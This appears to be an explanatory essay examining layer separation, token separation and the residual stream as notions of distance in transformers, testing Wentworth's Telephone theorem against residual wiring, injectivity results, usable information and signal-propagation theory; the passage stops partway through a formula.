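# Layer depth, token position and the residual stream as notions of distance in transformers

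## What natural-abstraction claims require of distance, and how a transformer is built

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), revises them over a series of layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of such networks' internal mechanisms and their relation to behaviour. Researchers in this field often need to say how far apart two things inside a transformer are. They can count the layers between two components, or the words between two places in the text. They can also follow the routes along which content moves from word to word, or check whether two components use the same part of a shared vector. These notions of distance often give different results for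 the same pair.

The choice between these notions of distance matters a great deal for arguments about "natural" abstractions. These arguments hold that people and machines end up with similar concepts because only a small summary of any system affects things far away from it, and anyone who deals with the system from afar has to work with that summary. Physical space determines what counts as far away in a gas or a gearbox, but not in a transformer, because moving the chips that run it would not change what the network computes. Somebody therefore has to choose what "far" means inside the network before the argument can start, and a convenient choice could produce the desired conclusion by itself.

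### Information at a distance

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. The 2021 project plan *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions and hopes to prove theorems about convergence.

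A gear is a standard example. It contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. Similarly, an engineer describes a resistor by the relation between voltage and current and ignores its molecules. Once the engineer knows that relation and the values in it, the motion of those molecules doesn't help predict molecular motion in a distant part of the circuit.

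An earlier post by Wentworth, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, puts this more formally. It considers a set of variables $X_1, X_2, \dots$ and assigns each one a set of "nearby" variables. A good summary $f(X_i)$ keeps everything about $X_i$ that is relevant to the variables outside $X_i$'s neighbourhood. Relevance can mean either what $X_i$ reveals about those distant variables or how they would change if someone altered $X_i$. Both versions have counterparts in interpretability, where researchers record a network's activity and also intervene on it. Wentworth leaves the choice of neighbourhoods to the application, where they might be based on positions in space or time, or on the structure of a graph.

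In *Public Static*, two variables are far apart when their interactions pass through many variables in between. Those variables are noisy, and the noise wipes out fine detail. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Daniel Filan asked which notion of "far away" the theory uses, and Wentworth answered that it uses nested Markov blankets in a causal graph. A causal graph represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows. A Markov blanket, in Wentworth's usage, is a boundary through which every influence between the inside and the outside has to pass. Someone who knows the values on the boundary learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside, so the boundary is said to screen off one side from the other.

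The physical world has many such boundaries, and they are easy to find because physics is local. Nothing travels faster than light, so each thing acts directly only on its neighbours in space and time, and any effect on something distant has to cross every shell in between. But Wentworth added that the blankets need not be spheres, or even surfaces in spacetime, provided that all interaction goes through them.

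Filan then noticed that this gives no units. Shells can sit close together or far apart, so the theory cannot distinguish three units of distance from ten. Wentworth agreed and said the aim was to define what "far away" means. Direction also matters. If a house beams a television show from one antenna and its occupants' heart rates from another, blankets drawn outward along the two beams will pick out different information. The theory is easy to apply to a neural network because nothing in it depends on physical space, but this also leaves a lot of freedom to whoever applies it.

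### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth's main result about distance is the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0$ be the thing of interest and let $M_1, M_2, \dots$ be the contents of successive blankets around it. These variables form a Markov chain, meaning each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $M_n$ reduces uncertainty about $M_0$.

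The proof is short. A further step along the chain cannot add information about the start:

$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$$

The sequence never rises and never drops below zero, so it converges. The gap between neighbouring terms must therefore shrink to nothing, and for a Markov chain that gap equals $I(M_0; M_n \mid M_{n+1})$, the information about $M_0$ that $M_n$ holds and $M_{n+1}$ lacks. In the limit, then, an observer who sees $M_n$ and an observer who sees $M_{n+1}$ should arrive at the same probabilities for $M_0$. Write those probabilities as a function, $f_n(M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_n)$, and the result is

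$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{in the limit}$$

Information that persists over a long distance is carried by functions whose values agree from one variable to the next. Leon Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact version for variables with finitely many values. Two successive variables carry equal information about $M_0$ if and only if there is a function of each variable such that the two functions agree with probability 1 and each keeps all of its variable's information about $M_0$.

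Suppose, for example, that each message consists of two bits, both fair coin flips at the start. Every step copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After 20 steps, the first bit is intact, but the second matches its original value with probability of about 0.506 and carries roughly a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about it. The function whose value stays the same between successive messages is "read the first bit", and that value is almost all that a much later message reveals about the original.

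The physical counterpart is a gas, which *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) uses as a canonical example. Its molecules collide chaotically, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the observer can predict the gas from its energy, volume and number of particles, and knowing more about the starting state would not help even a superintelligence. Here the blankets are snapshots of the gas at successive moments, and energy is a quantity that stays the same from one snapshot to the next.

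The theorem is weaker than people sometimes assume. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, part of the appendix to a review by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, lists several gaps. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. It holds even for a chain that preserves all information forever, in which case the summary contains everything. The matching functions also need to agree only in the limit. In some chains, $f_n(M_n)$ and $f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$ get closer and closer but are never exactly equal at any finite step.

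In *Natural Abstractions*, the main review, Jenner, Lang and Chan also object to the infinite limit. Rotation is supposed to be the textbook natural abstraction of a gear, yet it is relevant only nearby, such as a few feet away, and noise has erased it by the time one reaches another galaxy. The abstractions that interest people seem to occur at intermediate distances, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also point out that the result depends on which blankets one draws. Part of the appeal of Wentworth's later work on natural latents is that it needs no notion of distance. Natural latents are variables that screen off the parts of a system from one another and that anyone can recover from each part alone. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops this approach.

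According to Wentworth, the Telephone theorem might be relevant to a neural network if one treats the network as a low-level system with some high-level logic in it, much as one treats a gas. But this would not explain how structure in the world comes to be represented in the network. The argument has a second gap, separate from the question of distance, because a feature could persist through a transformer's layers and still correspond to nothing natural outside it.

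### How a decoder-only transformer works

This section describes the decoder-only transformer, which GPT-3 and most later language models use. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix then supplies a starting vector for each token. The model keeps one vector at each token position and repeatedly adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each vector has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

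Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and only heads move content between positions. For a position $i$, a head scores position $i$ itself and every earlier position $j$, converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture to the stream at $i$:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

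The matrix $W_V$ determines what information the head takes from the source vector $x_j$, and $W_O$ determines the directions in which that information is added to the receiving vector. The scores come from two other matrices, so the head computes how much to take from each position separately from what it takes. The head's attention pattern is the set of weights $A_{ij}$ for a given text.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the inputs of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per token in the vocabulary,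 and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

There is also a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before a component uses it. Analysts mostly fold this step into the neighbouring weight matrices, which works up to a scale factor that varies with the input. The component-level picture is then very regular. Every head, MLP, embedding or unembedding is a component; a component reads the stream by applying a linear map to it and writes by adding a vector to it. If $h^{(\ell)}$ stands for the stream state after layer $\ell$, meaning the residual stream vectors at all positions together, then

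$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big) + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

This is essentially the equation in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper on how language models represent uncertainty. Applying it repeatedly shows that the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus the output of every earlier component.

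In an older kind of network without a residual stream, layer 30 receives only the output of layer 29, so anything from layer 3 has passed through the 26 layers in between. In a transformer, layer 30 receives a sum that still includes layer 3's output. That output can therefore act directly on any later component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

Distance in this architecture could be defined in several ways. Layer separation is the number of layers between a component that writes and one that reads, or between two stream states. Token separation is the number of positions between two tokens. An attention path is a route that carries content from one position to another through one or more attention layers, and one could measure distance by the number or strength of its steps. Components can also be separated by subspace (a set of directions within the stream's vector).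 Because the stream has many dimensions, two components may use different subspaces and so not interact, however close their layers are.

### Five requirements

The following five conditions that a distance inside a network has to meet are an interpretation of the Telephone theorem and of the objections to it. Wentworth does not set out any such conditions himself. Someone who wanted a different theory of abstraction might drop one or two of the five.

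The distance must be fixed independently of the correlations it is meant to explain. If a researcher calls two components far apart because their activity is barely correlated, it is true by definition that little information travels far. Physical distance avoids this problem because a ruler works the same way whether or not two objects are related. Layer numbers and token positions also avoid it, because engineers set the number of layers before training and the text sets the positions. Attention patterns are a harder case because the model computes them from the text whose structure is in question. A distance that relies on them may only reproduce the relationships the model has already computed.

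*Screening.* Whatever lies between two things must screen them off from each other, or the sequence is not a Markov chain and the proof fails at its first step. This condition is hard to meet in a network with so many direct connections. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) write a network as a composition $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ maps the input to an intermediate space and $f_2$ maps that space to the output. Such a space is a proper cut, since the output depends on the input only through it. In a transformer, the vector at a single position is not a proper cut, because later heads can bypass it by fetching content from other positions. Nor is the output of a single layer, because the residual stream still contains the outputs of earlier layers.

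Information must be lost along the way, or the theorem is true but useless. In the gas, chaos destroys detail. A transformer's forward pass, the run that yields one prediction, has no comparable source of noise, because each stream state completely determines the next, apart from rounding. Information about the input can vanish only where the network maps different states to the same state, or to states too similar to tell apart. The additive design makes this less likely, because information stays in its subspace unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues observe.

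There are two complications. First, transformers are finite. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so there is no limit to take, and we can only ask whether a measurable amount of information is lost over a few dozen steps. Jenner, Lang and Chan suggest in their appendix looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which $I(M_0; M_n)$ stays nearly constant, which seem a more promising target in a network than the limit. Second, mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to perform and practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message retains every bit of the original but is useless to any realistic reader. So a claim that information was lost or kept has to specify what kind of reader is trying to recover it.

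A distance should be invariant, meaning that it should not change when someone rewrites the same function in other coordinates. Elhage and colleagues show that the residual stream can be rewritten using any rotation $R$. If we replace each stream vector $x$ by $Rx$, and multiply every writing matrix by $R$ and every reading matrix by $R^{-1}$, the model behaves exactly as before, because a component that used to compute $Wx$ now computes $W R^{-1} R x = Wx$. Any distance based on which of the vector's coordinates two components use would change under the rotation, but angles between directions would stay the same.

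The same worry applies to natural abstractions in general. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The two positions carry redundant information, because each reveals something about the other. Describing the system by its centre of mass and the particles' separation instead removes the redundancy in their example. Physical locality partly answers this worry, since variables that blend several distant patches of space are an odd choice for most purposes. That answer doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no patches of space.

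Depth has a similar problem. Inserting a layer that adds zero to the residual stream of a 32-layer model produces a 33-layer model with the same behaviour, but every component before the new layer is now one step farther from every component after it. Filan's point about loosely packed shells applies here, and anyone can change the packing by adding such layers.

The distance must be *comparable* across models. Convergence is a claim about many systems, so testing it requires checking whether information that travels far in one model also travels far in others. Ten layers are most of a small network but only about a tenth of GPT-3. Dividing by total depth could correct for this, but it assumes that the halfway points of two models correspond, which needs its own empirical support. Token separation is easier to compare if two models tokenize text the same way, but they often don't.

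### Metrics and direction

None of the five requires a metric, which is what mathematicians mean by a distance. A metric assigns a number $d(a,b)$ to each pair of things. The number is zero only when $a$ and $b$ are the same, it is equal in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$. The Telephone theorem needs only an order in which one blanket lies beyond another. Claims about rates do need a metric, for example that a signal halves every five layers, or that dependence between words falls off as a power of their separation.

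Computation in a transformer goes one way, however, and this breaks the symmetry. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) represents the model as a directed graph without loops, with arrows that run from earlier writes to later reads. A head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 9, and within one forward pass the reverse cannot happen. Token 40 can draw on token 10, and token 10 can never draw on token 40. If distance measures how hard it is for one thing to influence another, then it is finite in one direction and infinite in the other. (When a model generates text, each word that it picks goes back in as input, so late layers do get to influence early ones, but only through the choice of a word.)

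The theorem still holds despite this. Mutual information is symmetric, and a Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain, a fact that Lang's proof uses. A stream state that screens the early layers from the late ones therefore does so in both directions. Layer separation, the absolute difference between layer numbers, is also symmetric and obeys the detour rule, but it doesn't measure influence. Two heads in the same layer are zero layers apart, yet neither can affect the other during that layer's computation because they work in parallel.

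## What the wiring alone says: every component joined to every later one, or a chain of states

Any distance based on a transformer's wiring automatically meets the independence requirement, but there are two ways to draw that wiring exactly. If the points are components, every component is one step from every later one. If the points are residual stream states, the state after layer 3 is 27 steps from the state after layer 30. Additivity makes everything near only in the first drawing. That drawing accounts poorly for screening, while the second accounts well for screening but poorly for loss.

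### Every component reads every earlier one

Number the attention and MLP blocks in the order in which they run. At some token position, let $x_0$ be the embedding and $w_j$ the vector that block $j$ adds. Block $m$ applies an input matrix $W_I^m$ to the running sum $x_{m-1} = x_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_{m-1}$, and because this map is linear, it acts on each part separately:

$$W_I^m x_{m-1} = W_I^m x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} W_I^m w_j$$

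Every earlier write has its own term, and none passes through a block in between. Each write is an output matrix times internal activations, $w_j = W_O^j a_j$, so block $j$ contributes $W_I^m W_O^j a_j$. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^m W_O^j$ a set of virtual weights, because it acts like a weight matrix connecting block $j$ directly to block $m$. Rotating the stream changes its individual coordinates but not the virtual weights, since $W_I^m R^{-1} R\, W_O^j = W_I^m W_O^j$.

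A 12-layer model has 24 blocks, which together with the embedding and the unembedding make 26 nodes. Each node connects directly to every later one, which gives $26 \times 25 / 2 = 325$ connections. There are many more if attention heads are counted individually, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does. The models in that paper have between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B). Qwen3 4B has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other, but excluding those pairs still leaves about 690,000 direct connections.

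If distance means the smallest number of steps, it equals 1 for every pair of nodes that can interact, so it can't rank one node as farther away than another. Other measures of length on the same graph can. The longest route from block $i$ to block $j$ passes through every block in between and takes $j - i$ steps, while the average over all routes is $(j - i + 1)/2$ steps. So "everything is near" follows from the wiring only if we measure distance by the shortest route.

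### Counting routes

The idea of counting routes comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), a paper on image classifiers with the same additive design. Veit et al. describe each route as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every block it goes through and a 0 for every block it skips, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ routes. The number of blocks on a route follows a binomial distribution with a mean of $n/2$.

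The 12-layer transformer has 24 blocks, and a route can go through or skip each one, so there are $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ routes from embedding to unembedding. On average, a route goes through 12 blocks. One route skips every block, 24 go through exactly one, and about 98% go through between 7 and 17.

It is tempting to treat these as 16.8 million separate contributions to the output, but they are not. Consider three blocks $f_1, f_2, f_3$ with input $y_0$. Veit and colleagues expand the output as

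$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

There are eight routes here but only four terms. If $f_2$ were linear, then $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ would split into $f_2(y_0)$ and $f_2(f_1(y_0))$, with one term for each route. This split fails when the block is nonlinear. Suppose $f_2$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $y_0 = 3$ and $f_1(y_0) = -2$. The block then receives 1 and returns 1. Feeding it the two parts separately and adding the results would give $3 + 0 = 3$. The block's effect on one route's signal therefore depends on the other signals that arrive with it. The final state of the 12-layer model is a sum of 25 vectors, the embedding and 24 writes, and most of those writes mix a huge number of routes.

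Routes do add up in one special case. Elhage and colleagues consider transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. For a model with one layer, they write the map from tokens to output scores as

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. In each product, the part before the $\otimes$ mixes token positions and the part after it acts on each position's vector. The first term is the route that skips the layer, and every head adds one more. Even here, the attention patterns $A^h$ come from a nonlinear function of the text, so the routes add up only if we hold the patterns fixed.

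### A direct connection can carry nothing

The wiring lets every component connect to every later one, but it doesn't determine how strong each connection is. Each head uses a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and the virtual weights between two heads are zero if their subspaces don't overlap. Early writes may also have less effect in later layers, because normalisation shrinks them as the residual stream grows.

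Virtual weights can also overstate how strongly two blocks are connected. Elhage and colleagues point out that the first half of a 50-layer model has about 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream. They found hints that some components free up space in the stream by reading a direction and writing back its negative. For example, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. If block 8 writes $-w_3$, then block 20 receives $W_I^{20}(w_3 - w_3) = 0$ from blocks 3 and 8 together, however large its virtual weights with block 3 are. Block 20 is still one step from block 3 in the wiring, but block 3's output no longer reaches it.

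### The same model as a chain of states

In the component graph, no set of blocks between block 3 and block 20 can screen block 3 off from block 20, because a direct connection joins the two. (The embeddings of all the tokens would screen them off, but only because they determine everything that follows.) We can instead cut the whole graph in two, say after block 12 of the 24 blocks in the 12-layer model. The embedding and 12 blocks are then on one side, and the other 12 blocks and the unembedding are on the other, so the cut crosses $13 \times 13 = 169$ connections. These carry 13 different outputs, and a blanket made of those outputs would have to contain all 13.

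But the later blocks never read the 13 outputs separately. They read the sum, so the sum at every token position is enough. Additivity thus connects everything to everything, and it also lets one vector per position stand in for all those connections. For the stream states, this means that

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = F_{\ell+1}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $F_{\ell+1}$ is everything that layer $\ell+1$ does, including copying its input forward. These states form a Markov chain. Anyone who knows $h^{(10)}$ learns nothing more about layer 11 or anything after it by looking at what layer 3 wrote. Layer separation is now a true path length, since the only way from $h^{(3)}$ to $h^{(30)}$ goes through the 26 states in between.

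The number of links still depends on design details. In most current models, a layer's MLP reads the stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it, so the state between the two blocks is also a valid cut. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* mentions an alternative, used in Google's PaLM, in which the MLP reads the state from before the layer. The sum after the attention block then screens off nothing, because the MLP bypasses it. The change affects every count for a 12-layer model:

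| | Attention, then MLP | Attention and MLP in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | 325 | 313 |
| Routes from embedding to unembedding | 16,777,216 | 531,441 |
| Mean blocks per route | 12 | 8 |
| Links in the finest chain of states | 24 | 12 |

The chain fixes the order of the states but not the units of distance between them, as Filan noticed about Markov blankets in general. Running the blocks in parallel pairs, for example, would halve the number of steps in the chain, but it wouldn't halve the distance across the network in any deep sense.

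### One hop or many steps

One could object that the chain is an artificial way to draw the wiring, because if layer 30 reads exactly the vector that layer 3 wrote, there is no clear reason to count 27 steps between them.

Wentworth has answered a similar objection about physics. After he presented the Telephone theorem, a reader pointed out that information can travel very far in one hop, as when someone looks up and sees a star, or in two, as when someone looks at a century-old photograph of a star. Wentworth replied that one can still treat these as many steps. The light has to cross light-years of mostly empty space, where it could fade or hit something, and the photograph has to survive year after year. It feels like one hop because each step preserves the information almost perfectly and represents it in the same way.

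The residual stream carries information much as space carries starlight. Each layer copies the stream and adds to it, so a vector written by layer 3 keeps its form at every step. The layers in between are still real steps, since any of them could erase the vector by writing its negative, just as a dust cloud could block the starlight. I think that's a good reason to accept the chain of states as a legitimate way to draw the wiring. But lossless copying is the default in a transformer, while starlight is an exception in physics, where most fine detail scatters within a short distance.

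### A single position is not a blanket

The states form a chain only if each one includes the vectors at all token positions, because attention heads can carry information past any single position. Another reader of the Telephone theorem noted that people who mishear something can ask again a week later, so information can disappear from a chain of messages and come back. A single position can similarly regain information from other positions, but the full state can't, because no information enters from outside it.

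The injectivity result in the next part complicates this. In almost every model, the vector at the last position of a text identifies the whole text, at any layer after the first attention block. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the text from that vector and then calculate everything else, so the vector screens off the other positions in the statistical sense. It doesn't screen them off in the causal sense, because if we hold it fixed and change the vector at an earlier position, a head in the next layer can read something different, which changes later states. Vectors at earlier positions don't screen off the others in either sense, because each depends only on the tokens up to its own position and cannot determine what comes after.

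### Does the chain lose anything?

The chain of full states meets the screening requirement, which leaves the requirement of loss. An injective map never sends two different inputs to the same output, so it loses no information. Many parts of a transformer are not injective. Normalisation, for instance, gives the same result for two vectors that differ only in length (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). But the only inputs that matter here are texts, which are far fewer than all possible vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that language models are not invertible on arbitrary inputs but are invertible on the restricted set they actually receive.

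In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability 1, a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length produces different final vectors at the last token for any two different texts. The proof assumes that training starts from random weights and runs for finitely many steps of gradient descent.

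For any two different texts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ at the last token, its embedding can separate them. If they differ earlier, a head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. The result still holds after training, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights that has volume onto a set that has none. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the argument covers all of them at once.

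The theorem has exceptions, but someone would have to build them deliberately, for example by giving two words identical embeddings.

Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in real models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. They then took the ten texts whose vectors were closest together and extended each with every word in the vocabulary, one word at a time. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and they again found no collisions.

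They also recovered texts from the states with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works from left to right. Once it has the first $t-1$ tokens, it runs the model on candidates for token $t$ and keeps the one whose vector matches the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions in a layer. The last vector alone would be enough in principle, but the paper gives no efficient method for that case. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats inversion as a problem with exactly one right answer that is hard to compute.

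This is a problem for a simple use of the Telephone theorem. Let $M_0$ be the text and $M_n$ the state after layer $n$. Then $I(M_0; M_n)$ equals the full entropy of the text at every layer. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* requires the probabilities that $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$ give for $M_0$ to agree, and they do, since both put probability 1 on the correct text. The "summary" that survives to distant layers is therefore the whole state, or equivalently the whole text. The state in layer 90 also fully determines everything the model computes from that text, from a trivial detail in layer 2 to the most useful concept, so this use of the theorem does not separate abstractions from noise.

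One could object that injectivity is a very weak property. Finitely many points scattered through a space with thousands of dimensions will hardly ever coincide, and the theorem sets no minimum distance between them. Several repairs start from this objection.

### Adding noise

If two states are almost identical, a little noise would make them impossible to tell apart, and information would be lost as it is in a gas. But the outcome depends on the location and amount of the noise. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still recovers the text exactly if the error at each position is less than half the gap between the two closest candidates.

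The gaps also grow with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last-token vectors was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Noise of size 0.01 would blur the closest pair in the first layer but leave every pair in the last layer distinct, so texts would seem to become easier to tell apart with depth. Much of this growth occurs because the vectors get longer. When Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, divided the gaps by the average vector length in each layer, they stayed roughly constant across depth. Noise proportional to vector length would therefore blur the closest pairs about equally at every layer. On this evidence, neither fixed nor proportional noise produces the steady loss that an argument about distance needs, although the measurements concern whole texts and a particular feature could still fade.

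Adding noise to recorded states also means they no longer form a Markov chain. The model computes layer 11 from the clean version of layer 10, so conditioning on a noisy copy of layer 10 doesn't make layer 11 independent of the earlier layers. Adding noise during the forward pass, before each layer runs, does give a Markov chain that loses information, but it changes the model, and the researcher's choice of noise determines how fast information is lost.

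### Finite precision

Computers already round their numbers, so perhaps no extra noise is necessary. Rounding must make some texts share the same last-token vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. A token from the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 carries about 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, however, and the full state doesn't have this problem because every new token adds another 4,096 coordinates.

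Von Strauss looked for such collisions in 100,000 samples of ordinary text, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, and found none at 16 bits or after rounding the recorded vectors to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

The greater loss in deeper layers under 4-bit rounding is weak evidence for layer separation. The rounding used one step size per layer, set by that layer's largest coordinate, so a few extreme values could make the grid too coarse for the rest. Von Strauss attributes the collisions to the rounding itself. The rounding applied only to stored copies of the states, so two texts that collided in one layer could separate again in the next. Rounding each coordinate also fails the invariance test, because rotating the stream changes which vectors land on the same grid point. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the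 model's weights to 4 bits instead of its states and found no collisions.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers. Von Strauss notes that it does not cover low-precision training or clipping (capping weights or gradients that grow too large), and considers injectivity under those conditions an open problem. The searches suggest that this gap matters little for ordinary text at ordinary precision.

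### Information that a limited reader can use

The third repair limits the reader without changing the state. Jenner and colleagues' one-way permutation shows why the reader matters. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns this point into a measure.

They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and define the reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ as the best score that any member of the family achieves:

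$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information is the improvement over seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, the usable information $X$ carries about $Y$ can differ greatly from what $Y$ carries about $X$, because it may be easy to compute $Y$ from $X$ but hard to compute $X$ from $Y$. Mutual information is also very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions, whereas estimates of usable information have error bounds that shrink as data accumulates, provided the family is simple enough.

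Linear predictors are a natural family for a transformer, because every component reads the residual stream through a linear map. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a linear predictor may be able to use little of the information in a state if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Usable information can therefore be lost between states even when the map between them is injective.

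Suppose an early state stores two independent fair bits, $(a, b)$, and an MLP then replaces $a$ with $a \oplus b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The later state stores $(a \oplus b, b)$. No Shannon information is lost, since the two stored values still determine $a$. But a linear reader can get one full bit about $a$ from the early state and zero bits from the later one. These amounts are reversed for $a \oplus b$.

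So usable information can increase as well as decrease. Xu and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it explains how a network can extract useful features from raw pixels even though processing never adds Shannon information. But it is a serious problem for the Telephone theorem, because the proof starts from the premise that a further step along the chain cannot add information about the start, which is false for a limited reader. Screening also fails, since a linear reader who already has the later state in the two-bit example would still gain a whole bit about $a$ by looking at the earlier one.

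One can restore the first step of the proof by giving the reader less computation at each layer, although Xu and colleagues don't propose this. In a model with $L$ layers, let $\mathcal{V}_\ell$ contain every predictor that $L - \ell$ further layers could compute with any choice of weights, followed by a linear readout. A reader at layer $\ell$ can use one layer to imitate the model's next step and then do whatever a reader at layer $\ell + 1$ would have done. Therefore

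$$I_{\mathcal{V}_\ell}\big(h^{(\ell)} \to Y\big) \ge I_{\mathcal{V}_{\ell+1}}\big(h^{(\ell+1)} \to Y\big)$$

and usable information can only stay level or fall with depth. Some of that fall reflects the reader's shrinking allowance and not anything that the model discards. In the two-bit example, a reader with one sufficiently wide MLP left can still recover $a$ from the later state, so $a$ becomes unusable only when no layers remain.

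## How fast signals fade with depth in theory

Information can survive to a network's last layer and still be too faint for any component there to use. To calculate how faint it becomes, researchers who study signal propagation usually feed two inputs to a network with random weights and track for how many layers its activity reflects whether the inputs were similar. Theory predicts that in plain networks, without skip connections, this trace shrinks by a fixed fraction per layer, so depth weakens a signal much as the thickness of a wall muffles sound. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as the residual stream does, slow the fading so much that a fixed number of layers is no longer a natural unit for measuring it.

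### Plain networks have a characteristic depth

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) studied fully connected networks in which each layer's activity replaces the previous layer's. They drew weights and biases from normal distributions with variances $\sigma_w^2/N$ and $\sigma_b^2$, where $N$ is the number of neurons per layer. They assumed that layers are wide enough for each neuron's input to be roughly Gaussian, and that the nonlinearity $\phi$ is bounded, as tanh is.

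Let $c_l$ be the correlation between two inputs after $l$ layers. It settles towards a value $c^*$ that is the same for every pair of inputs, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially:

$$|c_l - c^*| \sim e^{-l/\xi_c}$$

The length $\xi_c$ is the characteristic depth. What happens beyond it depends on a quantity $\chi_1$, the factor by which one layer multiplies the gap between two nearly identical inputs:

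$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\big]$$

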